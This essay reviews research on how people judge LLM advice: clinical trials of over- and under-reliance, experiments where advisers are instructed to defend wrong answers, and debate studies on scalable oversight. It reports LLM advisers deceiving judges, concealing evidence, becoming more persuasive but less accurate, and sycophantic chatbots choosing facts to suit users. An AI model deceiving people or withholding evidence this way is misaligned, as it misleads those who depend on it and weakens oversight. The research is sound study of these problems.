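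Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, so their acceptance was only loosely related to whether the advice was correct. They also trusted wrong recommendations less, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, which suggests that they often sensed a problem but accepted the advice anyway. In an exploratory analysis, this difference in trust was larger among people with over ten years' experience.

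The pilot has limits as evidence about experts. The participants came from an online panel that relied on self-reported qualifications, and nurses do not usually make diagnoses alone. In one of the two sets of cases, participants had only 45 seconds to respond, and the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Excluding those responses, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of right ones. The advice was also a fixed answer, so participants could not question it.

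### Too little reliance or too much?

In these trials, GPT-4 alone beat doctors who had GPT-4. One explanation, and the simplest, is that the doctors stuck to their own opinions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* covers a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a similar pattern. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, an AI system outperformed 78% of them at reading chest X-rays on a standard measure of accuracy, yet seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average. He attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning they gave the AI less weight than it deserved.

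The trial in Pakistan indicates the opposite, that doctors accept bad advice, and so does the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. That experiment also involved radiologists reading images, so the profession and the task can't explain why one group trusted the AI too little and the other too much.

GPT-4's score of 92% is weaker evidence of under-reliance than it looks, because GPT-4 earned it with the researchers' full prompt. A doctor who typed brief queries never saw the answer to that prompt, so she could not have rejected it. The 13 correct diagnoses that Kim's trainees left out are better evidence, because the trainees had seen the chatbot give them.

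The same clinicians can make both mistakes, as Choudhury's participants did. Which mistake is more common then depends on how often the AI is right. The table below applies the participants' two error rates to the pilot's mix of right and wrong advice and to a hypothetical AI that is right 90% of the time.

| Per 100 recommendations | AI right 48% of the time (the pilot) | AI right 90% of the time |
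|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 26 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 80 |
| Correct decisions from accepting everything | 48 | 90 |

These clinicians seem gullible when the AI is unreliable, even though their judgements are more accurate than its advice. When the AI is reliable, they seem stubborn and would have done better to accept everything. Real clinicians' rates would probably not stay fixed, because they would trust the AI more as it proved itself. But a trial that plants many errors will still mostly find over-reliance, and one that uses a very accurate model has little chance of finding anything but under-reliance.

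Both errors could come from doctors checking a chatbot's answer against what they already know. Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) interviewed doctors about how they use chatbots in clinical decisions, and the paper's title, *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, describes this habit. It is a natural way to vet an answer, and it works where the doctor's knowledge is sound. But it fails when she most needs advice, because she will reject the correction if she is mistaken and miss a plausible error if she knows little.

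Few studies are set up to tell the two errors apart. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, published up to October 2025. Accuracy was the most common main measure in studies of diagnosis. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on asking clinicians how they felt.

The models in these trials are also well behind current ones. Everett's 2026 paper used data from an early-2025 version of GPT-4, and Choudhury's vignettes, published in October 2026, also used GPT-4. Newer models make fewer errors, so doctors get less practice at noticing errors. Newer trials are moving closer to ordinary clinical work, though. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors received suggestions from a voice-based assistant while they were still questioning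 a simulated patient, and the researchers also saw signs of over-reliance.

### What a test of challenging would need

None of these trials shows whether challenging a chatbot helps a doctor judge its advice. Goh and colleagues compared doctors who had GPT-4 with doctors who didn't, so their result combines the effect of the first answer with any effect of replying to it. Kim's trainees switched between whole products. The researchers in Pakistan varied the quality of the advice, and the nurses' pilot involved no conversation.

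Everett and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of conversation, because they recorded which doctors replied to the chatbot. But the doctors chose whether to reply, and those who had doubts about a case would have had more reason to do so. Comparing the scores of doctors who replied with those who did not would therefore mix up the effect of the conversation with the difficulty that prompted it. Another group, given the same analysis and table as a fixed answer, would have allowed the study to separate the two.

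## Experiments comparing a conversation with a fixed answer

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments that varied how often an adviser was right and whether people received feedback. One experiment also compared a conversation with a fixed answer, which the trials with doctors had not done. The participants were psychology students at an American university in the first three experiments and American adults recruited online in the fourth, so none of the experiments tested professionals in their own field.

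### Advisers that were always, sometimes or never right

The researchers wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One asks whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to that size would be smoother. Another describes a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and asks when it was half as big as on day ten. The correct answer is day nine, and the tempting wrong answer is day five. In a trial run, 90 students got 47% of the questions right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

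Each participant answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered those five again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims, as in a consultancy experiment. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

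The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it defended the right answer in all four, in two or in none. It agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so agreement did not indicate how good the adviser was. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

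In Experiment 1, 123 students learned after every conversation whether the adviser had been right. The fifth question was one they felt unsure about, and 95% switched to the adviser's answer if it had been right all four times before. That fell to 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had never been right, even though students rated the adviser that was always wrong at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. Some of the switching was probably guesswork, since the researchers estimated that 40% of people this unsure would switch by chance.

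Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students and no feedback. The shares who switched were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the adviser's record made no difference.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to hold a conversation or read a one-line hint. This time the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always defended the wrong answer, so the share of students who switched answers directly measures over-reliance. In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone who received advice also received feedback.

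| Share who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: conversation, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: conversation, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
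| Experiment 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| Experiment 4: GPT-5, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

Only the rows for Experiment 3 measure over-reliance. In the other experiments, the adviser was right on the fifth question about half the time, so switching was often correct.

### Learning whom to trust

People in these experiments learned to distrust a bad adviser only when someone told them the right answers. This was true whether the adviser held a conversation or only gave a hint. Among students who got hints and were told the right answers, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong.

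Trust mostly started high and fell when people found out about mistakes, although the researchers had expected it to grow as a good adviser proved itself. In Experiment 4, 83% of the people who disagreed with GPT-5 came to agree with it in their first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers.

In an older study, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that judges could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback on the correct answers. The advisers estimated the years of historical events, and someone who dates the American constitution to 1450 is clearly a poor adviser. A choice between two answers reveals much less about the adviser, and Jones and colleagues suggest that an LLM's fluent explanation can also make an implausible answer sound reasonable.

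The students in Experiment 2 estimated that the adviser that was always wrong had made more mistakes than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. They had also resisted some of the wrong answers in the earlier conversations. Perhaps they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

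Immediate, authoritative feedback helped the students, but professionals often get feedback that is late or incomplete. If a chatbot wrongly tells the pharmacist to avoid a harmless combination of drugs, she will prescribe something else, the patient will be fine, and she will never find out that the advice was wrong. If it wrongly approves a dangerous combination, the first sign may be a fall in the patient's blood count weeks later, which could have several causes.

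### A conversation against a bare hint

In Experiment 3, students who could question the adviser were more than twice as likely to give up a correct answer for its wrong one as students who got a hint. Across all conditions, 42% did so after a conversation and 17% after a hint. When students received feedback and the adviser had always been right until then, the figures were 67% and 25%.

But the hint consisted only of "The correct answer is" and the answer, with no reasons. People in the conversation group got arguments as well as the chance to reply, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The instructions also described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have sounded less trustworthy than "an advisor". Isolating the effect of replying would have required giving the hint group GPT-4.5's best written argument and describing its source the same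 way to both groups.

The comparison looks more favorable to conversation in the first four conversations of Experiment 3, which included right and wrong advice on questions the students had answered confidently. When there was no feedback and the adviser disagreed with them, the students responded as follows.

| | Conversation | Bare hint |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 81% | 25% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 48% | 32% |

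Students who read hints mostly ignored them and were no more likely to accept right hints than wrong ones. Compared with hints, conversation raised over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from 32% to 48% but cut under-reliance (rejecting right advice) from 75% to 19%. If the adviser were right in half of its disagreements with students, students would end up with the correct answer about 67% of the time after a conversation and 47% after a hint. At these rates, conversation would do better whenever the adviser was right in more than about 22% of disagreements.

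This is encouraging, but the analysis was exploratory. Students who got correct advice had received only correct advice before, although the adviser's record did not seem to matter without feedback. In the experiment's first conversation, correct advice did only slightly better than wrong advice (65% against 59%).

### Reasons without a conversation

A written explanation can help people even if they can't ask follow-up questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a test with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only an AI's predicted answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct predictions, and found the right answer in 27.5% of cases where the prediction was wrong. With an explanation written by an LLM, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

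*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports the opposite result. People who saw only a prediction were fairly good at telling accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Persuasive explanations increased reliance on both, and on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones. People shown these explanations also took longer to decide, but didn't make more correct decisions.

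One possible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it. An explanation can point to the relevant step, and the reader can see whether it follows. People who can't check an explanation this way may have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. Explanations alone had large effects in both cases, so they probably account for a good part of the gap between conversations and hints in Experiment 3.

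The largest comparison between conversations and written arguments comes from politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), LLMs tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Some read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation, so both groups received arguments.

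A message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points compared with a control group, and a conversation with it moved them about 9.0. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. A single message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read a 200-word message, so some of the remaining third may come from the extra material and not from the exchange itself.

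Two other results are consistent with this. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added only 0.43 points on average. The most effective of the eight persuasion strategies was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, report that the density of checkable claims explained about half of the explainable variation in persuasiveness between models. The amount of information may matter more than how well a reply fits the person, though knowing someone's age and party is not the same as answering their objection.

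The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An expert therefore shouldn't treat a more convincing reply as better evidence. However, this result doesn't show that conversation itself makes a model less accurate.

Political attitudes are an imperfect stand-in for the questions that experts ask. Someone who moves ten points towards a policy has neither over-relied nor under-relied, because there is no correct position to compare against. People also hold political views partly because of their values and loyalties, which may make those views harder to change than students' answers to a question about sourdough. Jones and colleagues recorded average confidence shifts of 48 points in Experiment 1 and 82 points with GPT-5 in Experiment 4, on a comparable scale, when the advisers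 had always been right. Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade, while a pharmacist's chatbot usually has no such instruction.

### What people did with the chance to reply

Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues collected 3,563 conversations and classified what people typed. About half of the people receiving advice asked a probing question, and 31% explicitly disagreed with the adviser, but many never challenged it. The conversations were brief, with about six messages in total. In Experiment 1, they lasted an average of 1.2 minutes, although people had five minutes available.

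People who talked for longer might be testing the adviser more thoroughly. In Experiment 2, each additional message was associated with about 15% lower odds of switching, a result that only just reached statistical significance. The researchers found no such relationship in Experiments 3 and 4. Even if the relationship is real, it may exist because people who doubted the adviser from the start had more to say.

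The LLMs rarely conceded when challenged. They did so in 8.0% of the conversations in which they were defending a wrong answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they were defending a right one. A concession was therefore almost conclusive evidence that the original answer was wrong, and people treated it that way. When a model that disagreed with them conceded, only 8% adopted its original answer, compared with 71% when it did not. But a refusal to concede was very weak evidence that the answer was right. By the odds formula, it multiplied the odds that the answer was right by only about 1.09.

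Nearly half of the concessions came from the sourdough question, on which GPT-4.5 gave up the wrong answer 54% of the time. Anyone can check that question by halving the starter once, so a false argument is hard to sustain. GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations, but the researchers had by then removed the sourdough question. Ordinary chatbots, which aren't told to defend a particular answer, abandon right answers far more often than these models did, so a concession from one of them is much weaker evidence that the answer was wrong.

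The conversation helped people tell good advice from bad only when they already had a firm view. When people were only 50% confident in their original answer, right and wrong arguments persuaded them about equally (83% and 82%, according to the researchers' statistical model). At 90% confidence, right arguments persuaded 77% of those who were wrong, while wrong arguments persuaded 60% of those who were right. Even then, people were just 1.3 times as likely to be persuaded when the adviser was right, so being persuaded was poor evidence that the advice was correct.

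The students were wrong on 45% of the questions they had answered with at least 90% confidence. An expert should have more firm views than a student, and more of them should be correct, but she loses this protection on the unfamiliar questions where she most needs advice.

There is little direct evidence on expertise. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first, but no harder to persuade. Only 3% of these self-ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real experts. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation increase in their score on a questionnaire measuring this trait.

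In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 52.0% of people with less investment experience changed their rankings after talking to the AI, compared with 38.6% of more experienced people. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Since there was no correct ranking, the difference also doesn't show that the more experienced people were right to keep their rankings.

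### Explanations that people can question

Before LLMs became common, researchers hoped that people would rely on prediction software more sensibly if its predictions came with explanations. These explanations were usually charts, and a chatbot let people ask for the ones they needed. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who each judged ten loan applications. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) Participants first decided alone whether an applicant was creditworthy, then saw a prediction from software that was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision.

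One group saw only the prediction. Another also had a dashboard of explanations, such as the facts about the applicant that had counted most and the smallest change that would have reversed the prediction. The other three groups could get the same explanations through a chat. In the simplest version, participants chose questions from buttons and menus. The second version steered them back to the three facts they had based their own decision on. The third let them type anything to an assistant built on GPT-4; the researchers added this version after registering their plan.

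He and colleagues report average accuracy and how often people's final decisions agreed with the software. Those two figures are enough to work out over-reliance. Agreement is the share of decisions in which people accepted right predictions plus the share in which they accepted wrong ones. Accuracy is the share in which they accepted right predictions plus the share in which they rejected wrong ones. As 30% of predictions were wrong, it follows that:

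share of decisions accepting a wrong prediction = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) / 2

Dividing that by 0.3 gives over-reliance, and a similar calculation gives under-reliance. The results below are approximate because the published averages are rounded.

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Chat with buttons | Chat about the user's own reasons | Chat with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
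| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Under-reliance | 24% | 14% | 10% | 15% | 13% |
| Average time in the study (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group would have done better by accepting all the predictions. Explanations of any kind made people agree with the software more often, whether it was right or wrong. The agreement rates overstate how many people followed the software, because they include those who had independently reached the same answer. But among people who had at first disagreed with it, the share who switched also rose, from 31% with the prediction alone to 57% or 58% with explanations.

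He and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 amplified over-reliance, and the estimate of 93% is consistent with this. But the four groups with explanations did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the software, so the evidence against the GPT-4 version is weaker than the evidence against explanations in general.

Understanding did not improve either. The researchers write in their abstract that the chats gave people a better understanding than the dashboard, but they found no significant difference in how well people felt they understood the software. They also compared the three facts each person considered most important with those that had influenced the software most. By this measure, people who chatted with GPT-4 understood the software significantly less well than people with the dashboard or either of the other chats, although they had spent the most time. The researchers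 suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which an explanation makes people feel they understand something better than they do.

A smaller study gave everyone the same charts and varied only the help they had in reading them. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people whose jobs involved making decisions to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. All of them could see a deliberately flawed model's prediction and charts of how the model had weighed factors such as temperature and wind. Half could also question an LLM assistant, while the other half had a fixed list of written questions and answers.

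Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback, then made predictions without feedback or assistance. Their average error was 100.7 bicycles if they had used the assistant and 97.9 if they had read the fixed answers, compared with 120.6 for the model alone. On questions about how the model worked, the assistant group scored 50% and the fixed-answer group 47%. On questions about where it went wrong, the assistant group scored 34% and the fixed-answer group 31%, when guessing would have given 17%. None of the differences between the two groups was significant.

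With only 42 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Participants also made little use of either kind of help, so the study mostly compares having an assistant available with having a list available. Both groups performed better than the flawed model. As in Experiment 1, they had received feedback on the model's mistakes, but the study had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether the feedback was the reason.

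### A conversation that improved appropriate reliance

In an exploratory study, *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that conversation helped. Participants estimated applicants' chances of admission to a graduate programme. The researchers picked borderline cases, on which both people and the prediction software were right only about 50% to 55% of the time. Some participants worked alone, some had a conventional assistant that showed predictions with explanations, and some could discuss each case with a chatbot. Those with the chatbot relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions than those with the conventional assistant.

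The chatbot worked very differently from an ordinary one. Participants first broke their judgement into parts, for instance by stating how much an applicant's grades or research ability raised or lowered the chance of admission. The chatbot compared these assessments with the AI's and raised any differences. Either side could then give evidence, and the chatbot could question the participant's reasons as well as explain its own. Afterwards both could revise their assessments, so the AI's recommendation could also change.

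The evidence also came from a separate prediction model built from admissions data, which was more dependable than the LLM's general knowledge. The LLM turned the model's assessments into conversation. It therefore had less scope to invent reasons to support an answer, a practice Jones and colleagues had explicitly allowed.

Any of these features could have produced the benefit. Asking people for their own reasons was probably not enough by itself, since He and colleagues also collected people's reasons, and steered one of their chats towards those reasons, but accuracy did not improve. However, their software could not revise its prediction in response to anything the user wrote, so a user who found a flaw in its reasoning could only accept or reject the prediction, whereas in the admissions study a good objection could change the advice.

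The choice of cases also matters. When the person and the software are both close to guessing, there is little reason to trust one over the other, and working through the disagreement may bring out something useful. Ma and colleagues say that discussion may be unnecessary when either side is already very good at the task. Their participants also weren't admissions officers. They only needed to have been admitted to a graduate programme at least once, so they knew the process as applicants.

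To test whether the back-and-forth itself mattered, the experiment could have included another group that wrote down the same judgements and then read a fixed list of the points on which the AI disagreed. The pharmacist can use part of the method with any chatbot. Before asking about methotrexate, she could write down what she expects each drug to do and how much the low dose should matter, then compare the reply with her notes point by point.

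## Experiments in which people question an adviser assigned to argue one side

Jones and colleagues told their advisers which answer to defend, but a student could in principle settle most of the questions by thinking harder. The pharmacist often can't, because the answer depends on facts she hasn't seen. A stricter form of the consultancy experiment recreates her position by giving a document to the adviser but not to the questioner.

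Researchers run these experiments mostly to learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight. The results also show how much a person can learn from an adviser by questioning it.

### One adviser or two

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later studies follow. The adviser reads a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge sees only a question about the story and two possible answers, and has to decide between them. The adviser defends one answer, chosen at random, so it argues for the right one half the time. The judge questions the adviser, reads the replies and says how probable each answer now seems. The adviser can quote short passages, which the software marks as really being in the story, but the adviser chooses which passages to show.

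Because of the even split, a judge who always accepts or always rejects the advice will be right 50% of the time. The stories are fictional, so general knowledge hardly helps, and any score well above 50% has to come from telling good advice from bad.

Debate adds a second adviser, who has read the same story and argues for the other answer. Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. An adviser who quotes half of a conversation out of context has to expect the opponent to quote the other half. Michael and colleagues gave a lone adviser twice as much space per round as each debater, so that the judge could receive the same amount of argument either way.

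### People and GPT-4 as advisers in 2023

Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, served as both judges and advisers. In some sessions, GPT-4 was the adviser instead.

| Judges' accuracy | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 as adviser | 80% | 78% |

With human advisers, debate was significantly more accurate than questioning one person and took an average of 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0. With GPT-4 as the adviser, there was no detectable difference between the two methods.

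Human advisers who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Oddly, judges were correct more often when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended a right one (74%), so their over-reliance on GPT-4 was 13% and their under-reliance was 26%.

Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was bad at lying. A judge who caught it in a clumsy falsehood, or got it to make a good case for the other answer, had a strong sign that it was on the wrong side. There was no equally clear sign that it was on the right side, so judges still had some doubt when it was honest. It also quoted less than half as much of the story per round as human advisers did, and about a quarter of what it quoted was repetition. Questioning worked well here, but the adviser was poor at the job, and the researchers expected the advantage of questioning to shrink as models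 improved.

Judges who questioned one human adviser were right about three times in four, but their confidence when wrong hurt their scores. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability a judge gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so confident mistakes lowered it heavily. These judges averaged −1.24, while those who watched two people debate averaged −0.89. The judges who questioned one adviser would have done better by saying 50% and stopping at once, which would have scored −1. Without the deduction for extra rounds, they would have averaged about −1.

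### Whether it matters who asks the questions

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second step picked the one most likely to persuade. Twenty-one trained judges made 953 decisions about 47 questions. People were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with debate.

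The researchers also varied who asked the questions. In the interactive version, the judge questioned the adviser directly for three rounds. In the static version, another copy of GPT-4 Turbo asked the questions and the judge only read the transcript. They found no significant difference between the two versions. For debate, accuracy was the same whether judges could ask questions or only read. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the discussion towards whatever she is least sure about.

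This comparison is in one way better controlled than the one between a conversation and a bare hint, because both groups read full arguments under the same word limits. But the static transcripts of a single adviser already included questions from GPT-4 Turbo. People's own questions worked no better than the model's, and the comparison doesn't show whether either set worked better than asking no questions.

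Judges got 161 decisions wrong, and the researchers read all the transcripts to find out why. When the judge had faced a single adviser, the most common cause, present in 74% of the failures, was that the judge could not extract the key evidence. In 14%, the judge went along with the adviser despite having seen no plausible evidence, and 11% involved inattention. Michael and colleagues had found the same main cause in 52% of their failures with human advisers, but they had only about 25 such failures. Most of the misled judges in the larger study therefore went wrong because they were shown real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and had no way of seeing the others, not because they were careless or gullible.

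In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong answer, the adviser arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. More skilled debaters could fix this problem, but a more skilled adviser with no opponent would be better at hiding the evidence.

The experiments on persuasiveness support this. The researchers made advisers more persuasive by having models write more candidate arguments and keeping the most convincing. The accuracy of the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, fell as lone advisers became more persuasive but rose as debaters did. Writing more candidates helped lone advisers more when they were defending a wrong answer, perhaps because models already argue well for right answers and have more room to improve at finding deceptive arguments. A smaller test with human judges fits this pattern: weaker advisers, built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, persuaded people less, and whether they defended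 the right or wrong answer made less difference to accuracy.

LLM judges did become more accurate as their exchange with a single adviser grew longer, up to six rounds, and advisers arguing for the wrong side became less persuasive. Longer questioning may also help human judges, but the main experiment stopped at three rounds.

### Why questions miss what the adviser leaves out

Suppose one paragraph of the story proves the adviser wrong. The judge asks whether anything in the story contradicts the adviser, and the adviser replies with another passage in its favour. If the story had no such paragraph, an honest adviser might reply the same way. As Khan and colleagues point out, the judge can't easily tell whether the adviser is hiding evidence or there is none.

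The odds formula shows how little the judge learns. Say that an adviser on the right side never has a damaging passage to reveal, and one on the wrong side reveals it under questioning a quarter of the time. If nothing damaging comes out, the odds that the answer is right rise by a factor of 1/0.75, or 1.33, which takes a judge from 50% to 57%. Now add an opponent who has read the story and would find the passage 80% of the time. If nothing damaging comes out this time, the odds rise by a factor of 1/0.2, or 5, and the judge goes from 50% to 83%. (Opponents of right answers will also find passages that look damaging, so the real gain would be smaller.)

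A more specific question would be harder to dodge, but the judge has to know enough to ask it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One false statement in the experiment was that the United States explored supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and concluded that it wasn't viable. To defend it, the adviser had to argue that nobody had managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. In the debate, the other adviser brought up Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could have asked the first adviser many good, sceptical questions without raising it.

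Showing the judge more material doesn't solve this. In Michael and colleagues' human experiments, judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning one adviser, even though they saw less of the story (about 3.5%, compared with 5.8%). Lone advisers also quoted more per round. The researchers' explanation is that a judge has little reason to believe a lone adviser's claims, so the adviser has to keep producing quotations. In a debate, a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it.

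The opponent also has to look at the first adviser's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes preliminary tests on programming problems in which two advisers each defended their own solution without seeing the other's. The larger LLM judge did no better than with a single adviser, and the smaller one did significantly worse. If this holds for people, the pharmacist would gain more from showing one chatbot's answer to another and asking what is wrong with it than from asking the two chatbots her question separately.

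### Recent trials on COVID-19 and unfamiliar science

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people on COVID-19, a subject on which, unlike science-fiction stories, they had strong opinions to defend. The researchers, a different team from the one that ran the stock-ranking experiment, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These participants judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks". GPT-4o supplied the arguments, with scientific sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions in both formats.

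After people questioned one adviser, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. After a debate it went from 63.2% to 70.1%.

The published breakdown implies that people with the single adviser ended up accepting about 63% of its wrong answers and rejecting about 16% of its right ones. They were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to accept the adviser's answer when it was right as when it was wrong, close to the figure for the confident students in Jones and colleagues' experiments. When the adviser wrongly contradicted people who had started with the right answer, they switched to its answer about half the time.

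Carro and colleagues used a much newer adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Each person judged one pair of statements before and after either questioning a single adviser or reading a debate. Accuracy did not improve among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser, going from 51% to 49%. Among the 92 who read a debate, it rose significantly, from 41% to 58%. Confidence rose more among those who questioned a single adviser, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

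The two studies share a pattern that their averages don't show. The counts below come from the studies' published percentages. For the COVID-19 study, they cover only people with mainstream views, for whom the figures are complete.

| | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |
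| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

People who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one about as often with one adviser as with two. Adding a second, opposing adviser stopped people who were already right from being talked out of their answer. This makes sense if the problem is that advisers leave out facts. A lone adviser arguing for the right answer can supply the facts the judge is missing, but when a lone adviser argues for the wrong one, nobody reminds the judge why her first answer was good.

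Neither study is conclusive. Sceptics in the COVID-19 study did somewhat better with debate (69.0% against 64.3%), but the difference was not significant. In the science study, the people who read debates started with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve, and with so few people, the nine-point gap between the groups at the end could easily be chance. People also chatted live with the single adviser but read the debates as finished transcripts. That makes the result more relevant to whether conversation helps, because the people who improved could not ask questions.

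The way arguments are presented can sway a judge even when both sides are heard. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective puzzles, then reworked one side's speeches using jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression, without changing the facts of the case. Across 369 people, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the reworked side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only versions that swayed at least one LLM, so the everyday effect may be smaller. Speaking order mattered more. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side went first and 41% when it went second. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though they may just have been more careful readers.

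### How much of this applies to an expert with an ordinary chatbot

Unlike the pharmacist's chatbot, the advisers in these experiments were told to persuade, and half of them had to defend something false. But the judges failed mainly because they never saw some of the evidence, and a chatbot can leave out evidence without trying to deceive the pharmacist. It may not have found the relevant document, or it may have picked facts that suit the view her question revealed, as the sycophantic chatbots in Chandra and colleagues' simulations did. In either case, she has the same difficulty asking about evidence she hasn't seen. If the chatbot missed a study, it can't tell her about it when she asks what it missed.

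The even split between right and wrong answers is further from ordinary use. It rewards suspicion, which leads to many mistakes when the adviser is usually right. If people treated a chatbot that is right 90% of the time as Michael and colleagues' judges treated GPT-4, rejecting 26% of its right answers and 87% of its wrong ones, they would make about 75 correct decisions in 100. Accepting every answer would give them 90.

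Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, accept that debate can easily beat a single adviser who is wrong half the time. They therefore also tested a version proposed in Roger's essay *Open consultancy*, in which the adviser chooses its own answer, much as a chatbot does. The judges, which were weaker LLMs, were just as convinced when the adviser had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen rightly. Adding an opponent made them slightly less accurate when the adviser's choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. However, on tasks where the judge could see everything the advisers could, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone, which fits the idea that an opponent is useful mainly for bringing out facts the judge can't see.

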